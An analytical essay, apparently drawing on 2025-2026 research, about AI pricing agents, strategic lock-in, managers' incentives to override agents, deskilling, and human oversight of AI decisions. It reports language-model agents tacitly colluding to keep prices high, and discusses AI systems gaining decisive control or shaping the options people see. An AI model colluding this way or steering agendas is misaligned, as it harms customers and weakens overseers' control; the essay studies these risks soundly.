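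Kang extends the result to agents that see only their own noisy profits, provided they learn enough about the profit from each combination. In lock-in that condition fails, because results from one plan give no information about the others. But drawing hypotheses at random can lead an agent to try those other plans. In the earlier choice between a safe low-price plan and a high-quality plan with an even chance of success, an agent that looked one year ahead never tried high quality. An agent that drew a hypothesis each year would act on the optimistic one half the time, so it would have an 87.5% chance of trying the plan within three years. If it thought success only 10% likely, it would still have a 65% chance of trying the plan within ten years.

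Kang tested the theory with a small language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games and reports results that fit the theory. In the version that followed the sampling procedure, the model picked the rival's strategy from a fixed menu and a program compared a fixed set of responses, both written by people. Reaching a Nash equilibrium also doesn't guarantee a good result, since repeated pricing games have equilibria with high prices and others with low prices.

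### What happens when one seller is a person

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) examines whether a human seller would bring down high prices in a market of AI agents. In its model, N sellers offer the same product, with no production costs and prices between 0 and 1. The seller with the lowest price gets all the customers, and sellers that tie for lowest share them. The AI agents begin in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which threats can keep the price at 1.

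One person then takes over the pricing from her agent. In the model, she follows a no-regret strategy, meaning that in the long run she does about as well as she would have with the best single fixed price. She doesn't need to understand the market or realise that prices are artificially high. An ordinary learning program could follow the same strategy.

In the simplest case, ten agents charge 1 and share the customers, so each earns 0.1 per period. If anyone ever charges less than 1, they will all drop their price to about 0.1. The person soon undercuts them, and they drop their price. She then learns to charge slightly less than 0.1 and wins every customer. The market price has fallen by 90%, but she still earns only about 0.1.

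Cleverer threats can keep the price higher. In the worst equilibrium that Collina and colleagues construct, the price after one person takes over is approximately:

Price = (ln N + 1) ÷ N

| Number of sellers | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.06 |

They also prove that no equilibrium can keep prices much higher than this if the person's firm was earning no more than the median seller. If the person takes over the most profitable firm, the price can stay close to 1. With several human sellers, the price falls further, regardless of how profitable their firms were. It is at most about 0.74 with two people, 0.41 with three and 0.09 with five, whatever the AI agents do.

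A single person's effect can disappear if the agents adapt. Collina and colleagues consider agents that have information about who has taken over and how she sets prices, and that reach a new equilibrium in response. The price can then stay close to 1 however many sellers there are.

The person in the main model adds no value for her own firm. In a Nash equilibrium, no seller can gain noticeably by changing strategy alone, so her firm earns no more than before, and she has used up her time. Customers do benefit, so an official who wants lower prices might welcome human sellers, but the firm's owners would have no reason to pay for one. The Cournot manager who ordered a switch, however, raised her firm's profit because her agent had been wrong about the alternative.

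The person lowers prices by behaving differently from the agents around her, and other software can do that too. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that identical language-model agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding more language-model sellers or Q-learning rivals also broke up the collusion. Differences in model size did not break it up, because smaller and larger models settled into a stable pattern of leading and following.

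Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers adopted AI, which fits their theory. But people don't always undercut, and a manager who matched the agents' high price would leave the market unchanged.

### Whether language models explore enough

In pricing experiments, an agent's exploration is hard to separate from its caution about rivals. The multi-armed bandit, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds, is a simpler test because it has no rivals. Trying every option means giving up some wins at first, but settling too early may mean never finding the best one.

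*TextBandit* (2025) gave this task in plain language to four small models, which had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. They often chose an option at random and stayed with it after a moderate number of results, even if another was better. Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89% of the time, but the larger Qwen3-8B did so only 37.5% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 32% and Phi-2 25%. The task involved no competitors or managers' bonuses, so neither can explain the poor choices.

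*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared GPT-4 with two standard exploration algorithms. GPT-4 could explore when prompted, but it struggled when the two options' chances of winning differed by only 20 percentage points. Small differences are hard for anyone to detect. If one option wins 60% of the time and the other 40%, it takes about 48 trials of each before the expected gap is twice its standard error. A firm comparing two business models this way, one at a time with each trial lasting a year, would need about 96 years.

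These results are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. GPT-4 is old, the other models are small, and forbidding them to reason removed an ability that a firm would normally use. GPT-6 Astra's results in the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that the best newer models are much better at this.

Instructions can also change how much a model explores. In pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, instructions that encouraged risky trials led to plans that put more emphasis on exploring and undercutting. Prices fell when the researchers inserted such plans into other runs. An owner worried about lock-in could therefore ask for more trials once, before the agent starts, and would not need a manager to intervene later. The owner might earn less, because a trial price may start a price war in a market where rivals retaliate.

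### A programmed rate of random trials

A firm can also make exploration automatic. Suppose the household-goods agent follows its own forecasts in 95% of weeks and picks a plan at random in the other 5%. If its catalogue has three plans, it will randomly try each one about once every 60 weeks. In a stable market, it would eventually learn what every listed plan earns, so belief-driven lock-in would end.

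Random trials may find a better plan too late for it to matter. An agent that picks at random from 100 plans in 5% of weeks tries each one this way about once every 2,000 weeks, or 38 years. A higher rate shortens the wait but costs more. If a random plan earns $10,000 a week less than the usual one, a 5% rate costs an average of $500 a week and a 50% rate costs $5,000. Calvano and colleagues point out that one firm's random trials also make it harder for its rivals' agents to learn, because the market keeps changing for no reason those agents can detect.

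Better rules direct the trials towards options the agent has little data on. One of these, UCB, adds a bonus to the score of any option it has rarely tried. But when Bichler and colleagues had two copies of UCB compete, prices stayed near the maximum, while most other standard algorithms reached the competitive level. A rule that explores well in a fixed environment can still fail when another agent follows the same rule.

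Random trials can remedy the neglect of options already in an agent's catalogue, but they cannot add an option that is missing from it. If the household-goods agent has 100 plans and renting is not among them, no weekly draw can select renting. Calvano's algorithms tried each of their 15 prices many times, but they could not choose a sixteenth or stop selling the product.

### Sameness across firms

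When firms have different blind spots, some can find a good plan that others miss. Suppose each of ten firms has a 50% chance of neglecting a good plan. If their mistakes are independent, all ten neglect it less than once in a thousand cases, but if they all use copies of one agent with the same starting beliefs, all ten neglect it half the time. Experiments by Keppo and colleagues show that differences in data and patience change what agents do, so firms that use the same model need not end up with the same strategy, though switching to a larger or smaller model may not make enough difference.

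On a larger scale, Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that the use of AI in science has gone together with a narrower research focus. Scientists still decided what to study, so this concerns people who use AI as a tool, like the investors whose software steered them towards familiar start-ups. It suggests that putting people in charge is not enough to protect variety. Each scientist may gain from choosing a topic where AI works well, even if science as a whole then explores less.

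### New ideas without people

Claims that AI produces new ideas alone often leave out the human work of choosing the problem and judging the answer. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language models held a high price and, without being told to, lowered it briefly to collect sales. But the researchers had set the task and the range of prices, and profit provided an immediate score. Under the lock-in model's definition, this was within-frame innovation, because every price in the pattern was available from the start.

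Research is a harder test because a good answer is more difficult to recognise. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. These researchers had both chosen the questions and judged the answers.

Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and researchers may judge an answer partly by how closely it resembles their own. Still, the outcome shows that an agent can carry out research without producing a result that experts accept. An agent designing a new business model has the same problem, because it can write the plan, build the website and place the orders without showing that the plan is any good.

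## Whether people would intervene even if they could

A manager who suspects that her agent is missing a better business model may still choose not to intervene. In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, Neshenko and Ryall work out when this choice is rational. In their model, the market has settled into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which nothing a firm experiences contradicts its agent's forecasts. One manager can pay for a single search for a business model that would lower her firm's costs. Theorem 3 gives the condition under which she expects the search to be profitable.

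### The manager's calculation

The condition uses eight quantities, most of which are the manager's own estimates:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples below |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value today of all future profits if she leaves the agent alone | 10,130 or 1,000 |
| η | Chance that the search finds a new business model | 0.5 |
| s | Cost saving per period from the new model | 100 |
| δ | Value today of 1 received one period later | 0.9 |
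| d | Periods the market takes to settle again | 3 |
| ω | Chance that the market returns to high prices | 0.8 |
| K | Cost of the search | left open |
| φ | Expected cost of disruption, such as retaliation by rivals | left open |

She can't know the saving, s, before she knows the business model, so she has to estimate it from a range. If she thinks it lies between 50 and 150, an optimistic estimate will be near 150 and a pessimistic one near 50.

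The firm is worth V if she leaves the agent alone, and V minus her costs if she searches and finds nothing.

If she finds a new model, the market needs d periods to settle. A saving of s in every period after that is worth s ÷ (1 − δ), since 100 + 90 + 81 and so on adds up to 1,000. With probability ω, prices stay high and the firm keeps the saving, so it is worth V + s ÷ (1 − δ). With probability 1 − ω, fierce competition breaks out, and the formula puts the firm's value at V − s ÷ (1 − δ). The average of the two is:

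V + (2ω − 1) × s ÷ (1 − δ)

This value arrives d periods late, so she multiplies it by δᵈ. Weighting success by η and failure by 1 − η gives the value of searching:

η × δᵈ × [V + (2ω − 1) × s ÷ (1 − δ)] + (1 − η) × V − K − φ

She then subtracts V, which she would have had anyway. The terms containing V combine into −η × (1 − δᵈ) × V, and the search pays only if:

η × δᵈ × (2ω − 1) × s ÷ (1 − δ) > K + φ + η × (1 − δᵈ) × V

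The left side is the expected gain. The last term on the right is a waiting cost, the profit she expects to give up while the market settles.

### A lucrative firm and a modest one

If the firm earns 1,013 a period, as each firm in the Cournot example does when both keep their output low, V is 1,013 ÷ 0.1 = 10,130. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 0.729 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 219, and the waiting cost is 0.5 × 0.271 × 10,130 = 1,373. The waiting cost exceeds the expected gain, so the manager would not search even if searching were free and rivals never retaliated.

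Another firm earns only 100 a period, so V is 1,000. Its expected gain is also 219, but its waiting cost is 136, so the manager goes ahead if the search and the disruption together cost less than 83. With these estimates, even a free search stops being worthwhile once profit exceeds about 161 a period.

Neshenko and Ryall conclude that the more reliably AI earns high profits, the less reason anyone has to innovate. The underlying economics is not new. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces profit the monopolist already has. The application to AI may be new, and Neshenko and Ryall write that, as far as they know, nobody has raised the issue before.

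### What happens while the market settles, and afterwards

The waiting cost is large because the formula sets the firm's profit to zero for d periods. The lucrative firm would lose 1,013, then 912, then 821 in today's money, or 2,745 in total, and half of that is 1,373. But a household-goods chain would keep its shops open during the three years it tries a new plan. The manager who ordered option 2 in the Cournot market earned more than before from the first trial. The formula also seems to count some losses twice, since φ already includes poor performance while the market settles.

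If the firm kept earning its usual profit during those periods and lost only φ, V would drop out of the condition. Both managers would then search whenever K + φ was below 219, however profitable the status quo was.

A different problem works in the opposite direction. Neshenko and Ryall describe the bad outcome as competition so aggressive that profits approach zero, but the formula subtracts only the saving. For the lucrative firm, that means a profit of 913 a period, which is hardly a collapse. If the firm is worth nothing in the bad outcome, the condition becomes:

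η × δᵈ × ω × s ÷ (1 − δ) > K + φ + η × (1 − ω × δᵈ) × V

The gain is now 292, but the cost on the right-hand side, before K and φ, rises to 2,111. Nothing changes for the modest firm, because its profit of 100 equals the saving and the original formula already left it with zero.

The table shows what each manager expects to gain from a search, before paying K and φ:

| Assumptions | Firm earning 1,013 | Firm earning 100 |
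|---|---|---|
| Original formula | −1,154 | 83 |
| Zero profit in the bad outcome | −1,819 | 83 |
| Usual profit while the market settles | 219 | 219 |
| Both changes | −447 | 219 |

With both changes, which seem the most realistic combination, the lucrative firm still doesn't search, because of the 20% chance of a price war rather than the wait. The theorem's main message therefore holds in this example, but only if managers fear that a new business model would destroy the whole industry's profits. A manager who expected rivals to ignore her new plan would have little reason not to search.

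The formula also uses a single number for the possible savings, which leaves out the value of rare discoveries. Suppose a successful search has a 90% chance of finding a worthless plan and a 10% chance of finding one worth 1,000 a period. The average is still 100, but the manager can discard the worthless plans. By the original formula, adopting the valuable plan would add 1,629 even to the lucrative firm. Her overall chance of finding it is 5%, so the search is worth about 81 before costs.

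### Where the two corollaries fail

According to Corollary 1, searching is never worthwhile if ω is at most one half, or if δᵈ is at most (K + φ) ÷ (η × V). Both parts are correct when the saving is worth at most V. They can be wrong for a firm with thin margins. Its costs are far larger than its profit, so it may earn 30 a period and still be able to save 100.

For that firm V is 300. If K + φ is 110, then (K + φ) ÷ (η × V) is 0.733, slightly above δᵈ at 0.729, so the corollary rules out a search. But the expected gain is 219, which leaves 68 after subtracting the waiting cost of 41 and the 110 for K + φ. The part about ω does follow from the original formula, but it fails once the bad outcome means zero profit, because a firm earning 30 has little to lose. Even with ω at one half, this manager could spend up to 87 on the search and the disruption.

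Under Corollary 2, if ω is above one half, searching becomes more attractive as patience (δ) rises. Since δ is high when investors require a low return, Neshenko and Ryall predict that utilities, conglomerates and state-backed companies will produce a disproportionate share of new business models.

The corollary is true if V stays fixed, but a patient firm also values its current profits more highly. For the lucrative firm, the original formula gives:

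| δ | Expected gain | Waiting cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 886 | −879 |
| 0.8 | 77 | 1,236 | −1,159 |
| 0.9 | 219 | 1,373 | −1,154 |
| 0.99 | 2,911 | 1,504 | 1,407 |

Searching becomes less attractive as the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the corollary's general claim is wrong. Its practical conclusion still holds, because the firm does search if it is patient enough. Here the discount factor must exceed about 0.981, which requires investors who accept a return of 1.9% per period. If a period is a year, few companies have such investors.

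If profit is zero in the bad outcome, even this conclusion can fail. A perfectly patient manager weighs an 80% chance of saving 100 a period against a 20% chance of losing 1,013 a period. Her expected gain is 80 and her expected loss is about 203, so no amount of patience makes her search. She would search only if the saving were more than about 253 a period.

### Owners, rivals and customers

The price war that the manager fears would be good for her customers. The table shows how much each group in the Cournot market would gain or lose per period if the firms produced more, leaving out the recording errors and rounding the results:

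| Change from the settled market | Her firm | Rival | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her firm alone makes 30 units | +113 | −169 | +366 | +309 |
| Both firms make 30 units | −113 | −113 | +788 | +563 |
| Both firms make 45 units and sell at cost | −1,013 | −1,013 | +3,038 | +1,013 |

Her firm gains in only one of these cases, while customers and society gain in all three. The more competition she would cause by intervening, the more society would benefit and the less reason she has to do it.

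The same comparison applies to the search in Theorem 3. Suppose both firms keep trading normally while the market settles, and a price war brings the price down to cost. The manager's owners then expect to lose 447 from the search. Society expects to gain about 1,030, because it benefits from the saving if prices stay high and from cheaper goods if they don't. A manager who serves her owners faithfully will therefore decline the search.

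However, high profits do not always come at customers' expense. If the household-goods chain is profitable because it offers repairs that nobody else does, disrupting its business could hurt its customers as well as its owners. An intervention can also be profitable but harmful, as when a manager adds a plan that hides fees until the last step of an online order. To judge whether lock-in is a social problem, an official would need to know where the profits come from.

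### Firms with nothing to protect

A newcomer has no profits in the market, so her V is zero and she has no waiting cost. If the bad outcome yields zero profit, a search that could earn her 100 a period is worth 292 before K and φ. The established firm earning 1,013 would refuse the same search even if it were free. This helps explain why Neshenko and Ryall expect entrants to supply more of the new business models.

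They add that newcomers have another reason to try something unusual, because they will lack agents finely tuned to the existing market. A settled market may be fragile when someone does this. But they also say that the incumbents' agents might learn to deter challengers through subtle, coordinated responses. An entrant also has to pay for shops, staff and advertising that an established chain already has, so her K may be much higher.

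The threat of entry can change the incumbent's decision too. V is 10,130 only if the profit of 1,013 lasts forever. If a newcomer has a 20% chance of wiping out that profit in each period, the status quo is worth only about 3,618. If a new business model would remove that threat, a search is worth about 1,437 before K and φ, even with three periods of no profit and a possible price war. A manager who sees a rental shop open across the road may therefore start searching even if her character and her agent haven't changed.

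### Managers who prefer not to decide

The manager in Theorem 3 acts purely in her owners' interest. Neshenko and Ryall leave the short-term focus of real managers to another paper, but that focus could easily keep a manager from intervening when the theorem would recommend it. Duke Corporate Education's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment* observes that a mistake threatens a leader's career if she made it herself, but is treated as the vendor's problem if an algorithm made it.

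Career worries can stop a manager from changing an agent's plan even when the company would expect to gain. Suppose a change has a 60% chance of earning the household-goods chain $500,000 and a 40% chance of losing it $300,000. The owners expect to gain $180,000. The manager would get a $10,000 bonus if the change worked and lose a job worth $150,000 to her if it didn't, so she expects to lose $54,000. She leaves the plan as it is, and nobody blames her for the missed profit. A manager who fears looking unnecessary may instead override good plans to prove that she is needed.

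Some evidence suggests a gap between seeing a need for change and acting on it. *Strategic renewal in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that 45% of companies acknowledge a need for renewal but only 17% pursue radical transformation. Reluctance to disrupt the business is only one of the barriers it lists. Others include disagreement among leaders and a lack of AI skills, so Theorem 3 could explain only part of the gap. Some of those companies may also need renewal but not radical transformation.

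A manager may also stop looking for alternatives because she is used to accepting the agent's answer. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before asking a model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide.

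But an override rate can fall either because the agent has improved or because the manager is paying less attention. If an agent's error rate drops from 10% to 1%, a good reviewer should override it less. A firm could test for inattention by adding 20 deliberately flawed plans to the agent's output each year. If the manager used to catch 15 and now catches 5, she has stopped checking properly, even if the agent's real plans have improved.

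### Whether unused skills fade

Managers who rarely make strategic choices may also become worse at them. The best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

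*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found adenomas in 145 of 648 such examinations (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

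The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) reports that Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

Later research did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

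| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but had no lasting effect on their skill. The result for experienced doctors doesn't rule out a decline, because the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI entirely, whereas the Polish doctors did unassisted examinations while their centres were using it routinely.

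AI might even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later work, but the study covered only six doctors. Together, the medical studies give reason to worry about loss of skill but don't establish that it happens.

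Losing skill could be a smaller or larger problem in strategy than in colonoscopy. A doctor repeats the same task hundreds of times a year, while a manager may change a business model twice in her career. She therefore has less routine skill to lose, but also fewer chances to notice that she is getting worse. In Theorem 3, lost skill would reduce η, the chance that her search succeeds. For the firm earning 100 a period, halving η to 0.25 would reduce the value of a search from 83 to 42. If K + φ were 60, she would search before losing the skill but stay with the agent's plan afterward.

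*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how such losses could spread. In the model, good decisions combine general knowledge that a community shares with knowledge of a particular situation. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, agentic AI gives people less reason to learn, and their learning maintains the shared knowledge. Modestly accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI can do more harm through lost knowledge than good through better advice. A retail manager who stops studying her customers may thus save her own firm time while making it harder for others in the industry to think of a new business model.

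The opposite can also happen. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a junior researcher for whom AI raises the chance of success now but prevents learning by doing. AI can lead the researcher to choose an easy short-term project, but it may also increase the human capital the researcher acquires. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures what has happened to managers.

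### Measuring who decides

A firm could lose the ability to intervene without making any single decision that looked like a mistake. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to track this loss using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can together settle a choice, and minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

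Suppose three managers at the household-goods chain choose plans by majority vote. Any two can decide, so there are three minimal coalitions of two people each. The chain then replaces one manager with an agent that has a vote. There are still three minimal coalitions, but two now include the agent. If the chain later lets the agent decide everything, the agent alone is the only minimal coalition.

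Moon and Boudreaux treat a single minimal coalition that decides every choice as the end state of this erosion. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. Tracking membership is essential because a founder who decides everything herself also forms a single minimal coalition, but her firm is still under human control.

The example includes two of the ways they think AI can erode human agency: people lose their place in decisions, and AI systems gain one. A third way is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people see. The three managers might keep all their votes, but if the agent picks the five plans that reach the meeting, they could never choose a plan it had left out. This resembles lock-in, except that in the lock-in model the agent's own catalogue may lack the better plan.

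Boudreaux gives three reasons why lost control might be permanent. The AI systems in charge would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems embedded throughout an organisation would be costly. The first reason doesn't apply well to a shop whose owners can switch the agent off. The other two apply to ordinary firms, and in Theorem 3 they would appear as η falling and K rising the longer the firm waits.

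The RAND model measures who has power over a decision, not whether the decision is good. A chain could score well by giving three poor managers a veto over an excellent agent. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas like democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, where legitimacy matters as well as results. For a retailer's strategy, their more useful recommendation is to check regularly whether people could still take decisions back from the agent. The household-goods chain could do this by having its managers draw up one yearly plan without the agent.

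### Scheduled audits of the catalogue

Neshenko and Ryall propose a similar routine. The agent would update its forecasts and choose among existing plans as often as necessary. Managers would less often hold a frame audit, a scheduled review of whether the agent's catalogues need new kinds of plan or outcome. Persistent forecast errors, repeated breaches of the firm's constraints or an outside shock would also be reasons to hold one. The fixed schedule matters most because a locked-in firm's forecasts are accurate, so there would be no forecast errors to prompt an audit.

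They would also have the firm keep a frame ledger, which records each change to the catalogues and the first use of each new plan. This would help distinguish the agent's learning from people's additions. Managers should also watch for false variety: plans that look new but rely on the same causal logic as the old ones, such as a "members' club" that merely gives cardholders the usual discounts.

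An audit could also include a pre-mortem, which Duke Corporate Education recommends. Before a major commitment, a team imagines that 18 months have passed and the decision has failed badly, and its members write down why. Managers could do the same for the decision to leave the agent alone, which otherwise rarely appears on an agenda.

Theorem 3 implies a limit to what audits can achieve. They ensure that somebody searches, and they may lower K, but the lucrative firm in the example would refuse to search even if K were zero. Its managers could run a thorough audit every year, find a promising plan and still have good reason not to use it. Trying the plan in 2 of 40 shops would help more. If that put only 5% of the firm's profit at risk, the waiting cost would fall from 1,373 to about 69. The trial would not remove the fear of a price war, though, unless rivals ignored it because it was so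 small.

Neshenko and Ryall offer no evidence that frame audits work, and their theorems do not cover them. The closest evidence is about one skill an audit needs, finding useful ideas in other industries. Csaszar and colleagues describe an experiment by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam that compared people with eight language models at matching analogies to business problems. People overlooked many valid analogies but rarely misapplied one, while the models found nearly all the valid ones along with many false ones. This suggests that in an audit, AI should propose ideas and people should reject the bad ones. It also casts some doubt on the assumption that people are the ones who notice what is missing.

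A large company could test audits by taking 60 similar divisions that use the same agent and randomly assigning 20 to have no audit, 20 to have a yearly audit by a second AI system, and 20 to have the same audit with managers taking part. After several years, it would compare the groups' profits, minus the cost of the audits. The difference between the first two groups would show what auditing achieves without people, and the difference between the last two would show what the managers add.
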